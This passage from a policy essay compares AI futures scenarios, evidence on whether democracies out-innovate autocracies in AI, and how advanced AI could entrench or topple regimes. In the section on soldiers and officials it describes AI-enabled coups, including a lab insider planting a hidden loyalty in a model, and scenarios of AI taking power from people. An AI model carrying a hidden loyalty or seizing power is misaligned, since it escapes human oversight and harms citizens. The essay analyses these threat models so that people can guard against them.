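This ending also shows how a count of democracies could mislead. V-Dem might well class China as a democracy because it holds elections, even though a committee of Americans, most of them unelected, controls the world's most powerful technology. Introducing the sequel, Rodriguez and Cox describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second is an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse.

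### The sequel and other scenarios from 2026

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027* by a team that includes several of the original's writers. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its timeline, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, about two years later than in *AI 2027*, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

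Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. Other countries join as observers with little say, in exchange for a share of the benefits.

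The plan includes limits on economic growth, because small differences in growth rates would soon upset the balance. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio between them would shift about ninefold in America's favour within ten years. The two countries therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that both monitor.

China's regime survives in this version. Around 2040, AIs take over a few ultimate powers, including control of nuclear weapons, but the American president and China's paramount leader continue to make everyday policy. The change from *AI 2027* makes sense for a plan that needs China's agreement, since the Party would hardly accept a deal that it expected to lead to its fall. Regime type is now a fixed background condition. Without a plan, Alexander sees a danger of "oligarchy or extinction", and Axios' *First look*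 (2026) lists concentrated AI power in countries and companies among the problems that the plan's slowdown could reduce.

Critics think this leaves out too much politics. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the claim that power would not concentrate in China by default. He argues that the claim holds only for the global technological race, because AI could give the Party more power over its own people even if China never took the lead. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government doesn't take over the AI companies, given that it has the legal means and voters dislike the companies. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

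Two other publications from 2026 give regime type more space. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, divides the future into four phases:

1. The United States and China both pursue AGI.
2. One of them is close to it.
3. One of them has it.
4. Both have it.

CNAS stresses that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength or influence. CNAS lists "downstream political effects" last among five ways AGI could shift power between countries. Regime type matters more in the recommendations, where CNAS urges the United States to offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy.

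Anthropic's *2028* (2026) distinguishes most sharply between democracies and autocracies. The paper argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of "authoritarian governments" such as China's, because AI will soon allow rulers to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Regime type is a cause in this argument, which depends on what an authoritarian government would do with a lead in AI. Anthropic is a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models) and competes with Chinese companies, so it stands to gain from policies that hold them back.

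### Shared people and institutions

The acknowledgements in Global Trends 2040 connect it to several of these groups. The National Intelligence Council thanks RAND, CNAS and a dozen other organisations for research and for commissioned assessments of trends and scenario development. Its reviewers included Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022. Another reviewer is listed as "Jeff Alsott", probably a misspelling of Jeff Alstott. Pavel and colleagues thank Alstott as one of RAND's managers, and CFG consulted him about its scenarios.

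The Council also exchanged ideas with the OECD's foresight unit and with Policy Horizons Canada, a government foresight office. Cass-Beggs headed strategic foresight at the OECD before he joined CIGI, and Policy Horizons staff led two of the discussion groups at his workshop.

These links show that government foresight and AI scenario work share a professional community, but not that the AI scenario sets took ideas from Global Trends. RAND's commissioned work went in the opposite direction, to the Council, and the acknowledgements don't describe its contents. Global Trends and the AI scenario sets may both have inherited the same tradition, since Kahn developed his scenario methods at RAND in the 1950s.

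The AI groups have much closer ties with one another. CFG used Kokotajlo's 2021 story as a model and sought comments from him, his co-author Eli Lifland and both CIGI authors. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027*, which Pavel and colleagues also cite. So when several of these scenario sets treat concentration of power as a central problem, we should not count them as independent confirmations.

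### Four similarities with Global Trends

**The axis method** is the only similarity with a documented origin. CFG drew on Shell's scenarios and Norwegian planning. RAND had its own planning tradition, although its grid of two variables looks much like Shell's early grids. The method did not come from Global Trends 2040, which published no axes.

The Council names rival blocs by regime type in Competitive Coexistence, and Anthropic and RAND do the same, at least in places. The most likely common source is American foreign policy, which has long presented the country's rivalries as contests between free and unfree governments. Most of the AI scenario sets instead name the United States and China, which avoids the question of which bloc an American ally such as the Hungary or Türkiye of 2025 belongs in.

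RAND's Wild Frontier is as fragmented as the Council's Separate Silos, but because borders are too weak rather than too strong. Chips and AI models spread so widely that governments can't contain them, and companies, criminals and political radicals gain capabilities that used to belong to states. (In the interviews, RAND had described an early version as "neo-medieval".) CFG's Decentralised Mayhem has a similar cause. A research collective breaks the safeguards of a freely available model, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack companies and local governments.

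Renaissance of Democracies depends on the link from openness to innovation. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 similarly thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major advance in AI, because the United States was better at empowering private companies to innovate. Their claim is narrower than the Council's, since private enterprise can flourish without democracy.

Later scenario sets more often explain China's position by its lack of computing power. In CFG's Big AI, hardware constraints hold China back. In The New '90s, export controls may do so, and in *AI 2027* China remains short of chips even after its companies pool the ones they have. A democracy without chips would fall behind too, so these explanations depend little on regime type. A Chinese breakthrough in chip manufacturing would therefore change these scenarios even if China did not become freer.

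### Concentration of control instead of regime type

The AI scenario sets focus mainly on how many actors control the most capable AI, and sometimes on who within a company or government gives it orders, rather than on how states are ruled.

| Set | Who controls AI | Place of regime type |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | One leading actor or several | Label in one scenario, cause in another |
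| CFG | One dominant developer or several | Not a core parameter |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Many developers, two or one | Implied by "checks and balances" |
| *AI 2027* | A small committee, or the AI itself | Outcome in one ending |
| AI Futures Project | Two governments that inspect each other | Fixed background |
| CNAS | Neither superpower, one or both | One of several political concerns |

The change is useful because regime type doesn't apply to companies, such as the firms in CFG's Silicon Blackmail, which control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. CFG also warns that power could become concentrated among chip suppliers and data centre owners, which would threaten the sovereignty of countries that depend on them, especially in the EU. An EU member could lose much of its freedom of action this way while remaining just as democratic.

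Power can also become more concentrated while elections continue as normal. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the line between public and private power may fade, because a company with very powerful AI could influence the government, and a government with such AI could take over more of the economy. A country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index might change little until someone used that power against a court or an election.

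The new vocabulary also makes it easier to discuss dangers within the United States, a subject the National Intelligence Council avoided in its scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the people who might acquire unchecked power are American executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues had more freedom than the Council because they didn't work for the government. It probably also helped that they could warn about concentrated power without accusing a particular party or president.

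But we can't learn whether anyone can restrain developers by counting them. Suppose a single public laboratory builds superintelligence. An elected parliament might supervise it, courts might hear complaints against it, and voters might replace the ministers in charge. Or it might answer to a dictator. Both cases would be Hyperpower in CIGI's scheme. Ten laboratories in ten dictatorships would look reassuringly decentralised, although the people in those countries would have no say in what the laboratories did.

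This problem underlies Friedman's objection to Plan A. An even balance of power between the United States and China limits what each can do to the other, but not what the Party can do in China or a president can do in the United States. The concentration of power among countries and within them can move in opposite directions. A government might even justify greater control at home by citing the need to keep up with its rival.

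Scenario authors also lose a large body of evidence. V-Dem's data go back to 1789, so an author can check how often democracies erode and what usually follows, but no comparable record exists for control over AI. CFG's definition of a clear front-runner, a developer at least one year ahead, is precise enough to use but does not cover who governs the developer. In discussing The AGI Coup, in which AIs take power from people, Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that human models of regime change are "inherently limited" when applied to AGI.

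Once an AI rules, it probably hardly matters whether the previous government was elected. Until then, people decide who controls the AI, with or without courts, legislatures, elections and the press. At the turning point of *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's leaders and defence officials face their choice amid a public outcry, which happens only because the evidence leaks to the public. In a closed autocracy, censors might have suppressed the story within hours. Regime type is therefore a cause of the most important decision in the scenario, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues never made it a variable.

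## Do open societies build better AI, as Global Trends 2040 assumed?

ODNI's *Renaissance of Democracies* assumes that repression drives talent away and state direction wastes money, so autocracies fall behind in AI and other technologies. The National Intelligence Council was less certain outside this scenario. According to ODNI's *Technology*, planned economies may react faster to new technologies, though possibly with less variety and efficiency.

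The assumption combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Democracies innovate more in general | Countries that become democratic do not become more productive |
| Repression slows AI innovation | Companies that help a state control its people develop more AI |
| Repression drives researchers abroad | More of the best researchers work in autocracies than before |
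| State direction wastes money | State contracts lead to useful products without harming other companies |
| Autocracies therefore fall behind in AI | Their best models keep up |

### Democracy, growth and innovation

AI is too new for a long comparison between regimes, so the general evidence comes from economic growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They combined several data sets to decide which countries were democracies, and found 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it.

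A simple comparison of incomes would be misleading. Democracies differ from autocracies in their history and culture, and countries often democratise after a slump, so some of their later growth may be ordinary recovery. The study's basic model tries to remove both problems:

*Income this year = β × democracy + γ₁ × income last year + … + γ₄ × income four years ago + country effect + year effect + error*

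Income is the logarithm of GDP per head, and democracy is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 if it isn't. The country effect controls for lasting differences between countries, the year effect for worldwide events, and the four earlier incomes for the slump.

The estimate of β, the gain in the first year, is about 0.79%. Most of each year's income level carries over into the next (the four γs add up to 0.963), so the gains accumulate. The estimated gain is 17% after 25 years and about 21% in the long run, which is 0.787 / (1 − 0.963).

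Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results with two other methods, estimating the gain at 20 to 25%. The first method compared countries that democratised with autocracies whose incomes had followed a similar path. The second used regional waves of democratisation, on the assumption that a wave makes a country more likely to democratise for reasons unrelated to its own economy.

But the study gives little support to the claim about innovation. Democracies had more schooling, lower child mortality and more economic reform, and probably more investment. The study's closest measure of innovation is total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that democracy affects it. Two of their three estimates are negative, one is positive, and none is clearly different from zero.

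Even a clear effect on productivity would be hard to apply to AI. The average autocracy in the data had an income of about $2,000 per head, and poor countries raise their productivity mainly by adopting existing technology, which is a different task from inventing new technology.

The growth estimate is also disputed. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, used the same data but let the effect vary by country, and found an average gain of about 10%. Eberhardt also removed observations step by step, starting with the countries that had the shortest records or with the latest years. Removing 3 to 7% of the data was enough to make the result based on regional waves statistically insignificant. Eberhardt's own estimate held up until at least a third of the data was removed.

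Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, reaches the opposite conclusion for recent years. Between 2001 and 2019, a one-standard-deviation increase in a country's democracy score lowered its annual growth by 2.2 percentage points. Narita also finds that democracy reduced productivity growth and research spending, which would reverse the Council's claim.

This estimate seems too large. Narita puts the United States and China three standard deviations apart, which would account for 6.6 points of growth a year. The actual difference in those years was about seven points, so regime type would explain nearly all of it, leaving almost no role for catch-up growth in China, which began much poorer. Narita identifies the effect of democracy from historical features, such as the death rate among European settlers, that may influence modern growth in other ways.

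*Does democracy cause growth* (2019), a meta-analysis of earlier research, gives a more moderate result, a positive effect about a third as large as that of human capital (people's education and skills). The effect differs between regions and decades. So democracy probably does help countries grow, but we can't infer from this that it helps them invent.

### How police contracts helped Chinese AI companies

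The best test of whether repression slows AI innovation comes from facial recognition in China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three kinds of data:

- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020
- about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies
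- the software that 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies registered with the government

They first found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

Police bought the most AI where unrest was already common, which would distort a simple comparison between places, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the technology worked. On days with unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affected whether it also broke out in a given prefecture. One standard deviation more police AI reduced this effect of the weather by a quarter. The estimate is fairly imprecise, but AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools,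 had no detectable effect.

A company's contract counted as politically motivated if it came from a public security agency in a prefecture that had just had above-median unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they got the contracts.

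Government work might also give a company political connections or prestige, so Beraja and colleagues then compared the police contractors with companies whose first contracts came from other government agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still produced more software in most versions of the analysis. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, although very few companies in the data exported.

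Police data is a likely reason. A 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people. A company that learns to recognise faces on this scale can use much of what it learns in a system for shops.

These results contradict the strong form of the Council's claim, since repression created demand for a new technology and the companies that met that demand became more innovative. They also weaken the claim that state direction wastes money, because Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts reduced output at companies without them. But they could not check whether facial recognition drew engineers away from other kinds of AI or other industries, which would account for much of any waste.

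The study also counts products without measuring how original they are. Beraja and colleagues describe most of them as small inventions, and they don't claim that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from repression. A democracy could produce a similar effect through a different agency. Their examples include DARPA (the US military's research agency) and Israel's army, which have both helped create commercial technology.

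### Does the result extend to general AI?

In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues argue that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other if the technology increases the ruler's power and the ruler's demand for it leads to innovation that is useful elsewhere.

Facial recognition meets both conditions. General AI probably meets the first, because a system that can read and summarise text can also read citizens' messages. The second is more doubtful, because language models learn mostly from text, much of it from the internet, and police video adds little. Their developers also depend less on the police for revenue, since they sell to businesses and the public. Censorship may even be a handicap, because a Chinese company has to prevent its model from discussing forbidden subjects.

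The paper also argues that autocrats can seize successful companies or punish their owners, which discourages people from building them. Beraja and colleagues mention Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who they say was detained for months after angering the Communist Party. But they argue that a ruler who expects to need AI for a long time has a reason to leave its developers alone. General AI could also give the Party such a reason, even if the Party never buys much of it for the police.

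### Where AI researchers work

MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were working. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, the share in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share in China rose from 11% to 28%.

China was still losing talent, however. In 2022, 47% of these researchers had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

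The United States attracts and keeps many Chinese researchers, as the Council expected, but China now trains so many that it can lose many of them and still have a strong AI industry. The figures on this come from conference papers. The leading companies now publish less, so the figures may miss some of the people who build the most capable models.

The data also don't record why people moved. Some may have wanted political freedom, but American companies also offered higher pay and more computing power. Researchers might leave a poor democracy for the pay and computing power too, as many Indian researchers have done. If Chinese researchers moved for those reasons, their move was an effect of wealth, and a change of regime in China would not necessarily bring them home.

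### The gap in late 2026

American companies have the most capable closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service. The strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, was 177.

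China is ahead among open-weight models. Raschka's 93-day figure comes from comparing a Chinese open-weight model with American closed ones, so the models differ in how they are released as well as in where they were made. Companies that give their models away may have different aims and budgets from companies that sell access.

The gap depends on what researchers test. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. Its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, gives a longer estimate for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be more accurate.

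The gap between U.S. and Chinese models can also change within weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon with 53 each. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the company's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither country's political system changed in those six weeks, so a score from any one month is weak evidence about how regime type affects AI.

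A gap of several months may not matter much in practice, because a government would not need the world's best model to develop some cyberattacks. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

### Why the gap is not the effect of regime type

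The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Developers need these chips to train and run large models. If a shortage of chips explains the gap between American and Chinese AI, the cause is American policy.

Regime type may still matter indirectly, because American officials would probably worry less about selling chips to a democratic China. But through this route China would be behind because of American limits on chip sales, whereas the Council assumed the cause would be how China treats its own scientists and entrepreneurs.

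Private investment in AI is also very unequal. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put it at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024. These figures leave out government funding and much of what large companies spend on their own data centres. The United States is richer and has deeper capital markets, which would give it an advantage under almost any regime. But investors may avoid China partly because they fear its government.

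Investment therefore makes the effect of regime type hard to measure. If we ignore it, we may blame autocracy for a difference that comes from wealth. If we adjust for it, we may remove part of autocracy's effect, because fear of the government could hold back AI by reducing investment.

Chinese companies may also learn from their rivals' models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This lets a developer catch up without repeating all the research. American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this without permission. If they are right, comparing the two countries' models understates the American lead in the ability to invent them.

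In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) disagrees that Chinese progress depends on distillation. He points out that K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had strengthened their defences, and that Moonshot credits the predecessor's gains to its own changes in model design. The improvement is good evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much Moonshot had learned from American models before the defences were strengthened.

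The question is hard to answer mainly because only two countries lead in AI. The United States and China differ in regime type, but also in income, language, access to chips and the age of their technology companies. With only two cases, any of these differences could equally explain which one is ahead. Other countries add only a little evidence. The best models from France, Japan and South Korea, all democracies, are behind China's, and so are those from Russia, an autocracy. Size and money seem to matter at least as much as the political system.

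Following one country over time avoids some of these problems. China became more repressive during the 2010s. Yet by She Zongming's account, the Chinese model Kimi K3 (the predecessor of K3.1 Pro) cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from more than a year to about four months. This suggests that repression does not quickly ruin AI research. The United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell sharply in 2025, and American companies still lead.

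However, institutions may take decades to affect research. American AI still benefits from universities and immigration policies that are much older than the recent decline in democracy. China might also be well ahead by now if its researchers had been free to speak and its entrepreneurs safe from arrest. The comparison over time therefore rules out a fast, large effect but not a slow or moderate one.

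Studies within one country are more promising. *AI-tocracy* compares thousands of companies under the same government, so most differences between China and the United States don't affect the comparison. Researchers could use a similar design to test whether AI companies become less inventive after the government punishes an entrepreneur in their city or industry.

### Which parts of the assumption survive

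The claim about talent holds in a weaker form. Open, rich countries attract researchers from China and keep most of them, which is an advantage as long as those countries let them in. But China still has enough researchers.

The claim that repression stifles AI innovation is wrong as a general rule. It fails most clearly in surveillance, where the state is eager to buy and has a great deal of data. For general AI, repression may still slow companies down, but no study has yet measured by how much. The claim about wasted money is even less certain. It also describes China's AI industry poorly, because Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies that compete with each other. China combines political repression with considerable economic competition, and the Council's contrast between open societies and state-directed economies barely accounts for that combination.

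The scenario's outcome may still prove correct, since the Council placed American leadership in AI in the mid-2030s and American companies are ahead today. But the reason could be chips and capital rather than openness. Scenario writers can reasonably give open societies a modest advantage in AI if they also specify who has the chips, the money and the researchers. A scenario in which democracies win only because they are democracies assumes an effect that nobody has shown to be large enough to decide the outcome.

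## Would the usual explanations of why regimes last or fall hold under advanced AI?

Chips, capital and talent help decide which countries build the best AI, but we can't use them to predict what AI will do to those countries' governments. Global Trends 2040 and similar exercises explain why regimes last or fall with theories drawn from a world in which rulers need people to work, pay taxes, fight, run the government and provide information they could otherwise hide. Rulers in that world also need the public to be satisfied enough not to rebel. If AI did most of the work that rulers now need people for, the theories might stop holding.

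### Workers and taxpayers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European states became more responsive because they had to bargain with their people for money, labour and military service. The political scientist Margaret Levi had pointed out in 1988 that governments collect most taxes through willing compliance, since constant coercion would cost too much.

According to the research that von Knebel reviewed in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), elites gave the vote to people who might use it to take away their wealth partly because they needed educated workers for industry, and soldiers and taxes for war. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Where growth reduced inequality, it also made elites less wary of extending the vote, because poorer voters had less reason to demand heavy redistribution. Mobile capital had a similar effect, because owners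 who could move their money abroad had less to fear from a parliament that raised taxes.

The review covers only transitions that rulers started or helped along, which makes the interests of elites look more important than they would in a sample that included revolutions. Von Knebel also plays down the fear of revolt, mainly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is weak evidence about strikes. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Strikes hurt factory owners because they need the workers, so once machines can run the factories without them, it hardly matters whether elites originally gave way out of fear or self-interest.

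In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to existing democracies. They argue that states serve people partly because people vote, and partly because states can't function without people's labour and thinking. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. If AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of tax revenue, a government would have less reason to educate its people or keep their consent. This could happen without anyone planning it, as companies and governments adopted AI to keep up with competitors.

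The closest parallel to a state funded by AI revenue is the rentier state, which lives on revenue from oil or other resources. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes this comparison and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. The Gulf states suggest a different danger, in which people live comfortably but have little say in government. Von Knebel thinks such autocracies might be the most stable kind, because they would also be popular. Norway, however, was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The effect of AI revenue may therefore depend heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

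Governments could share the gains from AI through a basic income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

Ownership might protect people better. If citizens held shares in AI companies and courts enforced their rights, they would have their own income and the government would still have to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But that decline took generations, and most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999, so property and law can slow a loss of power considerably. They can't replace the ability to withhold something the government needs, however, because a government that controls the courts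 can cancel the shares. *Position* proposes passing the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. People without wages buy less, which could hurt the companies that pay for AI development, and serious unrest could disrupt the supply of chips and electricity. States might then depend on their people for longer than these accounts suggest.

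### Soldiers and officials

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that relying on soldiers and police restrains a government. It can't do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, and individuals among them can refuse orders.

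*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a leader with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy could rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at a frontier lab could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking and designing weapons. With enough of this help, a plotter would not need to win over any generals, so a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Forecasters usually treat coups in such countries as close to impossible, partly because a plotter there can't recruit enough people.

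Davidson and colleagues suggest several precautions, such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for secret loyalties and giving more than one institution access to the strongest systems. Military machines that refused to attack a parliament would restrain leaders as soldiers who refuse such orders do now, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts. That restraint would depend largely on who could change the machines' instructions.

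Civil servants also restrain governments quietly, for instance by not enforcing every rule. Bullock and colleagues cite Tesla's 2022 recall of driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers usually overlook this, but software makes every case visible to the regulator. If AI enforced all laws this strictly, rules that are bearable only because officials ignore them could become oppressive. Bullock and colleagues also expect automated agencies to leave decisions to very few people unless governments build in other sources of control.

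A common reply is that a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines must trust the machines and the people who run them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a regime cannot threaten an AI agent with prison or torture, or rely on its patriotism or gratitude, and because automation will leave more citizens unemployed and resentful.

This reply depends on developers failing to control their systems. If training works, a ruler has no need to threaten the AI, and resentful citizens are less dangerous to a government with automated police. The danger may extend well beyond the regime if training fails. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* commented that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it, which would make it easier for the AI to take over for itself.

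Technicians, security staff and suppliers would also keep some power over an automated state, at least until AI did their jobs too. They would be far fewer than today's soldiers, so a ruler could more easily pay and monitor them. But automated forces could all fail or change sides at once, because thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, whereas human soldiers make up their minds more or less separately.

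### What subjects conceal

In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, AI eases what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma: both subjects and advisers hide what they think from a ruler they fear, so the ruler can't tell real support from pretence. According to *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), a dictator may want objective information but be unable to get it, because information about the country comes through advisers.

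The University of Chicago working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how repression makes a regime safer for the moment but gives the dictator more to fear after losing power. The dictator therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which raises the risk of a disastrous decision.

Von Knebel thinks better information and decision-making is the democratic advantage that AI is most likely to remove. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from Moscow, but AI might be able to. Collecting all of a country's data in one place would then help an autocracy. In the Chicago model, a ruler has to choose between a loyal adviser and a competent one. AI could remove that trade-off if a machine could be both.

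The best evidence against this view comes from the political scientist Yang, whose *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem". People who live under repression censor themselves and pretend to agree with the government, so their data contains less information for training AI, and more repression makes the AI worse. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports that Yang tested this by scoring ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. He found that self-censorship and pretence could seriously impair such systems.

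Autocracies could get around this problem. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author point out that data from democracies, where people speak more freely, can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression. Advanced AI might also rely less on what people post and instead infer discontent from their purchases, movements and friendships, which are harder to keep faking for years. Yang's test used a censorship model, so it is weak evidence about a system with these abilities.

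Lian explains in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a regime using AI to predict who will revolt has to decide how suspicious someone must look before it acts. If 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning a revolt, and a system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, the police will have a list of 900 plotters and about a million innocent people. If they raise the threshold, they will harass fewer innocent people but miss more plotters. Lian thinks that no amount of data or engineering removes this dilemma.

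Better AI could still make it less severe, by reducing both kinds of error and making mistakes less harmful. Today a police force can't investigate a million suspects, but with a million AI agents it might be able to, and it could clear most of the suspects before they noticed they were being investigated. The targets may have AI too, and Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race in which governments try to make society easier to monitor while citizens use AI to disguise their finances, messages and identities.

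Even an accurate system helps only a ruler who listens to it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace are sceptical in *Spirals of Delusion* that rulers will, and MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes their warning that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". A developer who fears the ruler has the same reason as a human adviser to give answers the ruler wants to hear. The dilemma would then move from the ruler's advisers to the company that trains the model. It could be easier to solve with a model, because a ruler can test it repeatedly on questions with known answers, but that doesn't help much with questions such as whether a neighbouring country will resist an invasion.

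### A satisfied public

In his 1959 article linking income to democracy, Seymour Martin Lipset also argued that a stable government has to be effective as well as legitimate. Global Trends 2040 relies on a similar idea when it predicts that the regimes that perform best will last. According to ODNI's *State*, for example, China's large middle class is quiet for now, but an economic slowdown could change this.

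AI could improve or worsen a government's performance. Fast growth and better public services would make any government more popular. But *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that mass unemployment and falling wages could cause unrest and weaken democratic institutions, especially if technology changed faster than governments could adapt. Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme but unlikely case in which AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

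Under advanced AI, a government's survival might no longer depend on how well it performs. A failing government is in danger because discontented people can strike, withhold taxes or protest, and because soldiers may side with them. If AI removed these threats, a government could perform badly for decades and survive. Voters in a democracy could still remove a failing government, but only as long as the people or machines that carry out its orders accepted the election result.

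A government could also perform well while its citizens lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, in which politicians rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass and even what the law is. People still vote, but their votes have less and less effect. This government would be a success by the performance standard in Global Trends 2040.

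### Between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak

These arguments mostly predict stronger governments. Bullock and colleagues also consider the danger that governments become too weak. They use the "narrow corridor", the idea from economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that freedom survives only where the state and society are about equally powerful. A state that is too strong represses its people (the "despotic Leviathan"), and one that is too weak can't keep order or protect rights (the "absent Leviathan"). A country stays in the corridor only if the state and society each grow stronger as the other does.

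AI could make the state too strong if governments get the best systems and citizens don't, or too weak if powerful AI spreads so widely that companies, criminals and militias can overwhelm the authorities. Von Knebel mentions a prediction that non-state groups will have fully autonomous weapons within two decades. A government facing armed citizens might have to appease them again, but the same weapons would also be available to people who want no government at all.

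AI could also help society keep up. Bullock and colleagues suggest that personal AI agents could represent citizens' interests to the government, help large numbers of people negotiate and reach agreements, and audit public agencies in real time. One existing example they give is Community Notes on the social network X, where users add context to misleading posts and a published algorithm favours notes that people of different political views find helpful. AI could also help more people take officials to court, although Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-written law could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

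These tools would strengthen citizens only if citizens controlled them. An agent that runs on a company's servers, under rules the government can change, may stop helping its user in the dispute where they need it most. Courts also need someone to carry out their judgments. Better legal advice will not restrain a president whose automated police ignore judges, so AI can strengthen the courts only while some of the older restraints survive.

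### Could a regime become permanent?

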